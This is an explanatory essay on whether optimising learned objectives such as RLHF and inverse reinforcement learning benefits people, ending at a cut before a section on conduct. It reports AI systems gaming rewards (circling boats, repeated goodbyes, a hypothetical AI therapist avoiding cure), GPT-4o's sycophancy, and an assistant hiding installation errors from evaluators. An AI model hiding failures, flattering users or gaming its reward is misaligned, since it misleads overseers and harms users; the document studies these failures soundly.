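# Whether optimising learned objectives can be expected to benefit people

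## The claim and the steps it depends on

A learned objective is a function that engineers fit to data about people and a computer system then uses to score possible outcomes. The data may be choices, ratings, clicks or demonstrations of a task. For instance, a chatbot developer can collect users' ratings of past replies, fit a function that predicts the rating of a new reply, and train the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted ratings. Social media feeds and some robots work similarly.

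The practice of optimising learned objectives rests on the claim that people will be better off if a system infers from data what they want and optimises for it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives improving human lives as the ultimate goal of machine learning research, and proposes learning a reward function from users and then optimising it. The claim depends on a chain of steps, some statistical and some moral, and a system can succeed at one and fail at the next. It can still look too obvious to need a defence, because giving people what they want sounds like helping them.

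### Why developers learn objectives instead of writing them

Games come with a score, so a developer who wants a program to play well can tell it to maximise the score. Most of what people care about has no such score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, use the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its designer would have to define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task will often reward behaviour nobody wanted.

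Even a ready-made score can leave out what a task is meant to achieve. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise points in the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Its boat went round in circles indefinitely, collecting a high score without finishing the race. In other tasks, people balance several aims but find it hard to specify exactly how they trade them off. Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004).

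People can often recognise a good outcome they cannot define and do a task they cannot describe. Learning an objective from data uses both abilities.

### Three ways of learning an objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given recordings of a skilled driver, an IRL algorithm searches for a reward function under which that way of driving is optimal. Many reward functions meet this condition for any given behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere always does), so the algorithm needs further assumptions to choose among them.

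Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from human judgements. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. One process fitted a reward function to the answers while another trained the agent to score well on it, and the contractors then compared new clips of the agent. The method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

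In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team first trained the model to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers. The team then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty that grew as its answers drifted from those of the imitation-trained version. The penalty limits optimisation pressure, meaning how far training pushes a system from its starting point towards high scores.

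Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a person sees, usually learn from engagement. The social network X ranks posts in its For You feed with a neural network that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post in different ways, then combines these probabilities into a weighted score. According to the trade publication PPC Land, X released this algorithm in January 2026, and its learned predictions replaced features that engineers had designed by hand. People still have to decide how much each kind of engagement should count, because the predictions don't determine that.

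In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find a common assumption in methods that learn from different data. Work on IRL and RLHF treats human behaviour as an approximate attempt to maximise a sum of rewards, and many papers on recommender systems assume that people are most likely to engage with the items they find most rewarding.

### Notation and a model of choice

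Write r* for the true objective, the scoring of outcomes that the developer is trying to capture, and r̂ ("r hat") for the learned objective that comes out of the data. A policy, π, is a rule that specifies what a system or a person does in each situation. Let V(π) be the total score, by r*, that following π earns on average. The regret of a policy is the gap between the best available policy, π*, and the policy chosen:

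regret(π) = V(π*) − V(π)

Suppose the best possible chatbot would score 100 on r*, and training on r̂ raises the chatbot's r* score from 20 to 60. Its regret is 40, which is large, but it has still improved by 40. Christiano and colleagues apply a related standard when they ask whether their agent does nearly as well as one that optimises the real reward directly.

None of these symbols refers to welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead defines its R* as a person's true experienced well-being, covering both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. Under that definition, a high score is automatically good for the person, and the whole difficulty is in estimating R*. Keeping r* separate from welfare means that any connection between them has to be argued for.

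To get from choices to r̂, a developer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's objective produces that person's choices, mistakes included. The usual one for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Let Δ = r(A) − r(B) be the difference in reward between two options. Then:

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The parameter β measures how sensitive choices are to reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the better option almost every time. With β = 1, equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A, a difference of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. A developer applies the formula in reverse, so if 73% of raters choose A, the fitted difference is about 1. Only β multiplied by the reward difference affects the prediction, so doubling every reward and halving β would fit the same choices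 equally well. Ouyang and colleagues in effect set β to 1, so that the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other.

The model assumes that people err more often when two options are close, and that their errors do not lean consistently towards the worse option. Christiano and colleagues loosened this slightly by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however obvious the comparison. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this kind of noise cannot represent the systematic ways in which real people depart from their own best interests, for example by responding to how someone frames a question.

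### The five premises

With the terms in place, the argument from data to benefit needs the following premises.

1. The data identify the objective, so that r̂ is close to r*.
2. The objective is a proper guide to action, so that developers have good reason to make a system pursue it.
3. Satisfying the objective raises people's welfare.
4. The match between r̂ and r* survives strong optimisation.
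5. The preceding premises continue to hold as people change, and they hold across people who differ.

Researchers have stated parts of this list. Leike and colleagues assume that machines can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. Both assumptions concern whether the learning will work. The same paper sets aside whose preferences a system should serve and how to trade them off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify normative theses in the field, including that a system aligned with one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should do the same for their preferences in aggregate.

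An experiment with Meta's chatbot shows why the premises need separate evidence. Users of Meta AI can attach a heart (a "Love reaction") to any reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot on a combination of scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, with the hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and randomly assigned users to the versions. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none, a rise from roughly 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. This increase alone does not establish whether its users were better off.

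The learned objective predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate at which users gave hearts. But a heart is only a proxy for what a user wants from a conversation, and Han and colleagues do not claim to optimise true satisfaction. Users often gave hearts to friendly closing messages, and the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Identification could therefore fail for a user who wanted a correct answer, because r̂ could model hearts very well but r* badly.

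Even if the predictor had captured users' wishes perfectly, that would not settle whether the chatbot should act on all of them. Users rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the predictor sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data helped only marginally, so the team relied on the separate safety score to offset this. In doing so, they decided that some of what users respond well to should not steer the chatbot, and heart data could not have justified that decision. Gabriel makes the point more generally, using the distinction between facts and values to argue that studying what people do or believe cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. An argument also needs a bridge premise, which is a normative premise that connects facts about people to a claim about what ought to be done.

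Whether more hearts mean better lives depends partly on what welfare is, and philosophers have three main theories. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, and many add that only informed desires count. Objective-goods theories hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Gabriel finds that the most common accounts of well-being combine several factors, including objective goods.

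Meta's experiment measured none of these. The team chose hearts partly because they predict retention. When a new user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. But people also return to things that aren't good for them. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a reply could easily count as beneficial under one theory but not another. A warmer reply to someone in an unhappy relationship might be pleasant to read and exactly what they wanted to hear, but leave them worse informed and more alone.

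OpenAI had a more visible failure of the same kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after training that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users who tried the update in testing seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks several changes, not only the new ratings signal, may have combined to cause this, but users' approval in testing had not revealed the problem.

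Optimisation created a separate problem at Meta. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. This correlation was harmless until the team trained the chatbot to earn hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" then rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when hearts had a moderate weight in training and to 2.8% when they had a heavy one, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

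Finally, hearts come from particular people at particular times. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that RLHF optimises against a static snapshot of preferences, while users keep changing after the developer collects the data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. People also differ, and those who give many hearts have more influence on the chatbot's manner than those who give none, though both have to use it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a single reward model trained on pooled labels as an implicit rule for aggregating preferences, which nobody may have chosen on its merits. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of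 the time, and concluded that no one can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once.

### How strong a claim

"People will be better off" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

A guarantee that optimising r̂ benefits people must hold in every situation the stated assumptions allow, so one counterexample refutes it. The claim that optimisation makes benefit likely is weaker, and a counterexample counts against it only in proportion to how often such situations arise. Assessing this weaker claim requires a judgement of probability, which is demanding because there are five premises. If someone were 90% confident of each premise, and the premises were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 59%. The chance of benefit could be higher, since people sometimes gain from a system even when the argument for it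 fails.

The remaining, comparative version of the claim is that people do better with the optimised system than they would have done without the optimisation. This can be true when regret is large, as in the example of the chatbot that moved from 20 to 60. It can also be true of a system that harms people, if the unoptimised version would have harmed them more. Leike and colleagues use a comparative standard for alignment, saying that complete trust is unnecessary and that it is enough to be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. The main result from Ouyang and colleagues is also comparative. Their labellers preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, which is strong evidence of an improvement by the labellers' standards but little evidence about anyone's welfare.

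Comparisons also depend on the baseline. Meta compared its chatbot with the same chatbot without the heart training, but a user might care more about how it compares with having no chatbot. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) uses a baseline close to the user's. It models an algorithm that narrows down a set of items for a person who chooses with some error, and examines whether each person does strictly better with the algorithm than alone. Some mismatches between the algorithm's preferences and the person's help her, so r̂ can differ from r* and still leave someone better off. When users vary, however, designing one algorithm that makes all of them strictly better off is computationally hard in general.

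A theorem that no method can always recover r* from behaviour therefore counts against a guarantee, but not against the comparative claim. A randomised trial that measured users' welfare would directly test the comparative claim, but only for those users over that period. Neither would show that the next system is likely to benefit people, because that also requires knowing how often the conditions for failure occur outside the trial.

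## Inferring an objective from what people do and say

Suppose someone chooses between cake and salad many times and picks cake 80% of the time. The odds of choosing cake are then 4 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds equal exp(βΔ), where Δ is the reward of cake minus the reward of salad, so:

Δ = ln 4 / β

Since ln 4 is about 1.39, the inferred difference is 1.39 if β = 1. If β = 4, the person is more sensitive to reward, and the same choices imply a difference of only 0.35. If β = −1, the person tends to pick whichever option is worse by their own objective. The difference is then −1.39, and this person would be better off with salad.

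All three answers fit the choices perfectly. Watching the person for another year would give a more precise estimate of the 80%, but it would not reveal β, which is part of the behavioural model the developer has to supply.

Confusing β = 1 with β = 4 does little harm by itself. It multiplies every reward difference by the same factor, which Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The size of the rewards matters only when a developer weighs them against something else, such as a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the system. Getting the sign wrong reverses the ranking, so a system trying to help this person would always wrongly serve cake.

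### Any objective fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem extends far beyond the sign of one parameter. The paper describes a person by a reward function, r, and a planner, p (its term for a behavioural model), which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person's policy is therefore π = p(r), and an observer who sees π has to work out both p and r. To set aside any shortage of data, the paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation and how the environment works.

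Even then, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward function is. Someone who always eats cake might want cake, want salad or care only about becoming an astronaut, and in each case some planner turns that desire into eating cake.

Ng and Russell had already found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. That ambiguity is less troubling, because if a person acts optimally, an observer can resolve the part that matters by watching them in enough different environments. If the planner is unknown, no number of environments is enough, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's behaviour in all of them.

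A system that cannot rule out any reward function can do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. The largest possible regret, D, is the gap between the best and worst policies under some reward function. If that function's scores are reversed, any policy's regrets under the original and reversed scores add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

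For instance, suppose a system knows that one of cake and salad scores 1 and the other −1, but not which. Always serving the same one risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever food scores higher, which is half the maximum, and no policy has a better worst case. The bound means that a system that assumes nothing about planners can't be guaranteed low regret, but it doesn't show that high regret is likely, because it is derived without assigning probabilities to the reward functions.

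### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not exclude planners that ignore a person's desires, because such explanations are among the simplest available, even though they look contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and identify three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy.

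| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do anything else and fails every time |

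In any pair that fits the person's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the minimum possible complexity.

A realistic account of the person probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A record of the purchases includes this effect but doesn't label it as an error, so the program has to include that label as extra information. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support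 with qualitative evidence, not a proof.

The result about reversed preferences does not need the conjecture. We can take the most realistic planner and reward function anyone could find, reverse every reward, and add an instruction that makes the planner reverse its input before using it. The two reversals cancel, so the predicted behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

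One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic account takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as changing a sign take little code. To design a language that makes the right answer short, someone would already have to know the right answer. They also consider other measures of simplicity, and counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no real difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs in the table, but it should still allow others that split the complexity more evenly.

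They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot provide these assumptions. They see this as an instance of Hume's gap between facts and norms.

Looking inside a person's head would not by itself remove the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has cards that only one unlikely hand can beat, and she calls even though her opponent, Bob, is betting with great confidence. She may want to win money and have worked out that the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could check whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner,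 but would have to know that a variable labelled "cards" really represents cards. Working out what the activity in a human brain represents would be much harder.

### Whether perverse explanations matter in practice

Chatbot designers reasonably ignore the hypothesis that people want the opposite of everything they choose, but the success of existing systems doesn't justify ignoring it. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers usually preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's. This doesn't confirm that the reward model rewarded better answers rather than worse ones, because labellers who systematically chose the worse answers during training would presumably have made the same mistake in the evaluation, and the trained model would have scored just as well.

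We can exclude the perverse planner if we already believe that people are mostly competent at getting what they want. Guaranteeing benefit would require proving this belief, but claiming that benefit is likely requires only that the belief be probable, and it is hard to think of a safer one. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that current IRL methods can perform well on many well-specified problems, and that treating choices as rational is often an acceptable approximation.

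The more realistic danger arises when a person chooses well in most areas and badly in a few. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats errors as random could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still conclude that they value it. In terms of the cake example, β would be positive for most of their choices and negative for cigarettes. Such people are common. Assuming that people are mostly competent does not rule out this mistake, because the smoker is mostly competent. A developer would need a more specific assumption about where competent people go wrong.

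### Inferring biases along with preferences

Evans and colleagues tried to build in such assumptions with a model that allows for two kinds of systematic error. People may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and they may discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

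The model is given the routes that simulated people take to lunch on a small map. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. From her route, the model calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise. If it assumes that Alice knows which places are open and likes both branches equally, two explanations are plausible: either she behaves very erratically, or she moderately prefers the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

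In another test, the simulated person ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the cafe visit to noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. They showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe.

Shared human judgements about error might supply the missing assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people must already share some, because they often agree about one another's desires and mistakes and could not have learned to do this from observation alone. The experiment by Evans and colleagues provides some support. When they told 120 people that the walker knew the area and had previously gone to the cafe, the highest-rated explanations were that the walker had given in to temptation or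 had avoided it.

But the 54% figure has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. The model and the judges were similar mainly in their uncertainty. Uncertainty may be the right response to three trips, but it would not give a developer a clear objective to optimise.

People's judgements about error also vary more than this experiment could show. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study they cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared judgement is probably good enough to rule out absurd planners, and it offers some guidance about familiar temptations, but much less where people disagree about what counts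 as a mistake.

Evans and colleagues make a judgement of this kind when they treat the value a meal has before discounting as the person's preference, and the discounting as a bias. Someone who gave impulsive choices more authority than reflective ones could keep the same equations and conclude that Alice got what she wanted.

Listing every bias by hand would be impractical outside a small map. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a possible alternative, in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and is then fitted to the behaviour of someone with systematic biases. This approach still relies on a normative assumption, because the search avoids perverse planners only by starting near rationality.

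### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a developer would want to know whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong objective. Skalse and Abate study this mathematically. They assume that a person acts on the objective r* according to one behavioural model, while an algorithm infers the objective r̂ using a different one. They measure the distance between the two objectives on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that r̂ and r* rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and unrelated objectives are about 0.5 apart. A small distance limits the regret that optimising r̂ can cause, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

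They find that very small mistakes can produce large distances. One such mistake is in the discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Suppose a person can take 1 point now, or give up 90 points now and receive 100 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deal is worth −90 + 90 = 0, so the person takes the single point. With a factor of 0.95, the deal would be worth −90 + 95 = 5, and the person should accept it. An algorithm that wrongly assumes 0.95 can't reconcile the person's choice with their true rewards, so it will infer different ones.

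Making the mistake smaller doesn't solve the problem. If the deal is to pay 9,000 and receive 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor changes the deal's value by 10 points. Skalse and Abate prove that for all the standard behavioural models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave r̂ about as far from r* as an unrelated objective.

The same is true of errors about the effects of a person's actions. Suppose someone who steps to the right on ice is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally forwards or diagonally backwards. Objective A gives 1 point wherever the person lands. Objective B gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point a step, so people with either objective would behave the same way on ice. On dry ground, where people always land where they aim, stepping right scores 1 under objective A and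 −1 under objective B. An observer who sees a person with objective B step right on the ice, but believes the ground is dry, will infer that the person likes moving straight to the right.

Errors in measuring behaviour can have a similar effect. Someone who picks cake 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but the standard model assigns them opposite preferences. A person this close to indifference would lose little from getting the wrong dessert. However, a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly, with β near zero, also picks each option about half the time and could lose a lot. We cannot tell from the choices alone which kind of person made them.

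These are worst-case results, so one pair of reward functions is enough to establish them. The deal involving 10,000 points depends on huge losses and gains that almost cancel, and real objectives may rarely look like that. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this limitation and suggest that researchers might get better results by restricting the reward functions considered, or by asking only whether r̂ is close to r* with high probability. A developer would need to know something about r* beforehand to do either.

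They conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences from real behaviour may be prohibitively difficult, and that developers should examine learned reward functions carefully before relying on them. The results mean that having a nearly right model of people is not enough reason to think that r̂ is nearly right, but they do not show that inference usually fails.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

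Asking people to compare outcomes can make inference easier. If evaluators see everything that happens and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, enough comparisons determine, up to a constant, the total reward (the return) of every possible sequence of events. That is sufficient to identify the best policy.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI system does. They give the example of ChatGPT's users, who can rate its replies without having seen the web pages it consulted. Such evaluators have to rate the system on what they believe happened, but standard RLHF treats their ratings as though they described what really happened.

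In the main example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software, a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA. The driver installs correctly, which earns 1 point from the evaluator, but the CUDA installation fails, which loses 5 points. If the error message appears in the log, the evaluator scores the attempt at −4. The assistant can also run the installation with an instruction that discards error messages. The log then shows only the successful driver, and an evaluator who suspects nothing gives a score of 1. CUDA has failed in both cases, but the system learns from the comparison to hide the error.

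A little suspicion isn't enough to prevent this. If the evaluator assigns probability q to a silent log concealing a failure, and hiding the failure brings no extra penalty, the expected score is 1 − 5q, which is higher than −4 unless the evaluator is certain of a hidden failure. In Lang and colleagues' fuller version, hiding errors is itself penalised, and a sufficiently suspicious evaluator removes the incentive to hide them.

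To generalise from the example, Lang and colleagues compare the true return of a sequence, G, with the return that the evaluator would expect after seeing the available evidence, G_obs. The evaluator overestimates when G_obs is higher than G, and underestimates when it is lower. They then define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy, which is usually the best one by the true objective:

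- *Deceptive inflation*: the system's policy increases the evaluator's average overestimate and also looks better to the evaluator than the reference policy does.
- *Overjustification*: the system's policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimate, but achieves a lower true return than the reference policy.

Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. Hiding error messages counts because it gives the evaluator a falsely favourable impression and improves the system's rating.

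Overjustification is less obvious, since it can involve giving people accurate information. Suppose the assistant has to install NumPy, a programming library that produces no message when it installs successfully. An evaluator who sees nothing in the log may assume that the assistant never tried. The assistant can earn a better rating by switching on detailed logging. This leaves the evaluator better informed but worse off by their own objective, because they would rather not read pages of output.

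Lang and colleagues prove that these failures are unavoidable when the same events always produce the same evidence and standard RLHF, despite unlimited comparisons, leads to a policy that is not truly optimal. Compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would have rejected, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Making evaluators more suspicious may only replace one problem with the other. In one simulation, the evaluator believed that a silent log had a 90% chance of concealing a failure, and standard training produced overjustification.

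A developer who knew what evaluators believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had not fully determined the objective. For instance, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. The evaluator's feedback reveals only an average of the two outcomes' values, so a fitted objective could give an arbitrarily high score to the outcome in which errors are discarded.

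When the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in modelling the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, and shows that inference need not be extremely sensitive to every kind of error. It is difficult to apply in practice, because developers would need to know what each evaluator believes about everything the evaluator cannot see. It may be easier to show evaluators more of what the system did, at least for a sample of cases.

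### Rewarding means as though they were ends

An evaluator who sees everything can still give misleading ratings by thinking ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

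The reward of a state is how good it is in itself, while its value also includes the rewards it is likely to lead to. People often judge by value. When Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips lasting a second or two, they could easily have preferred the clip that ended in a promising position. The standard model assumes that they judged only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge by value and compare single steps, with unlimited data the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned function is a mixture of reward and value.

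This mistake can lead to bad results, even though giving a system credit for progress gives it an incentive to make progress. Marklund and colleagues show how this can happen in an environment with three states. The system starts in a common state worth 0. From there it can try to reach an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and then a goal worth a large amount, M. After reaching the goal it returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability, ε. The system can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

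If M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the best policy keeps moving and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 1.12 points a step. Suppose the learned objective mistakenly gives the intermediate state 2 points, a tenth of the goal's value, because people recognise it as a step towards the goal. Under this objective, a policy that keeps moving earns about 1.29 points a step, and one that stays in the intermediate state earns 2. The system therefore goes to the intermediate state and stays there. Its true score is −1 a step, the worst possible.

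The intermediate state would score far higher than this if the objective were pure value. With the same numbers, its value is about 16.8 points above the common state's, while the goal's is about 18.9 points above. Even a learned objective that was mostly reward, with a little value mixed in, could trap the system.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of an environment that make it vulnerable:

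1. Some states have high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
2. Other states have high value and the system can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Their proofs that confusing reward with value leads to the worst possible score cover only the three-state example, and they do not expect real learned objectives to fit their exact definition of the confusion. But in a longer 2025 version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues describe something similar in an agent that Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The learned reward function rewarded reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there indefinitely.

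The same version gives a hypothetical case with higher stakes. Therapists often treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first, then for longer. Experts who compared transcripts of therapy sessions would rightly approve of a patient's first successful minute. An AI therapist trained on their judgements might then learn to produce repeated short successes without ever extending the time, because curing the patient would end the therapy and therefore the reward.

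The provider could notice and correct this, but the system might then settle on another useful step. The provider might do better to ask evaluators instead to rate how good each action is compared with the best one available. In theory, a system can treat these ratings as rewards without changing which policy is best, but Knox and colleagues (2024) found that agents performed poorly in practice when the learned ratings were approximate.

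## Whether facts about behaviour can establish what is good

Even if a developer could infer exactly which objective a person's choices express, the developer would still need a reason to make a system pursue it. The person might want cigarettes, revenge or an easy way to cheat in an exam, and knowing this would not settle whether anyone should help them get it.

Critics of learned objectives give four arguments that facts about behaviour cannot supply this reason. They concern the logic of the inference, the bad conduct in the data, the ambiguity of choices and the form of moral norms. The arguments often appear together, but a developer could answer one without answering the others.

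### The missing premise

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Singer (2015) turns this remark into a principle in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. A normative claim is about what is good or what someone ought to do.

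Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, apply the principle to AI. They note that "values" can mean what people find desirable, which researchers can study by observation, or ethical principles, which in their view no observation can establish. It is easy to slide from one meaning to the other and argue that because people value something, machines ought to do it. That argument is invalid, but a bridge premise repairs it:

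1. People are observed to value X.
2. Machines ought to do what people are observed to value.
3. Therefore, machines ought to do X.

The conclusion now follows, but premise 2 needs a defence. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call a premise of this kind self-defeating. People do not want to have all the values they observe in one another, because they know they will observe bad behaviour as well as good. If they feel the same way about machines, a machine that followed the premise would learn that people did not want it to.

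This is a good objection to copying whatever people in general do. It is weaker against a narrower premise, such as that a cleaning robot should tidy a kitchen the way its owner likes. An owner can approve of her own taste and want the robot to follow it.

Researchers seldom say which premise they have in mind, so readers cannot check whether it is true. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 well-cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them.

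### Conduct that nobody should copy

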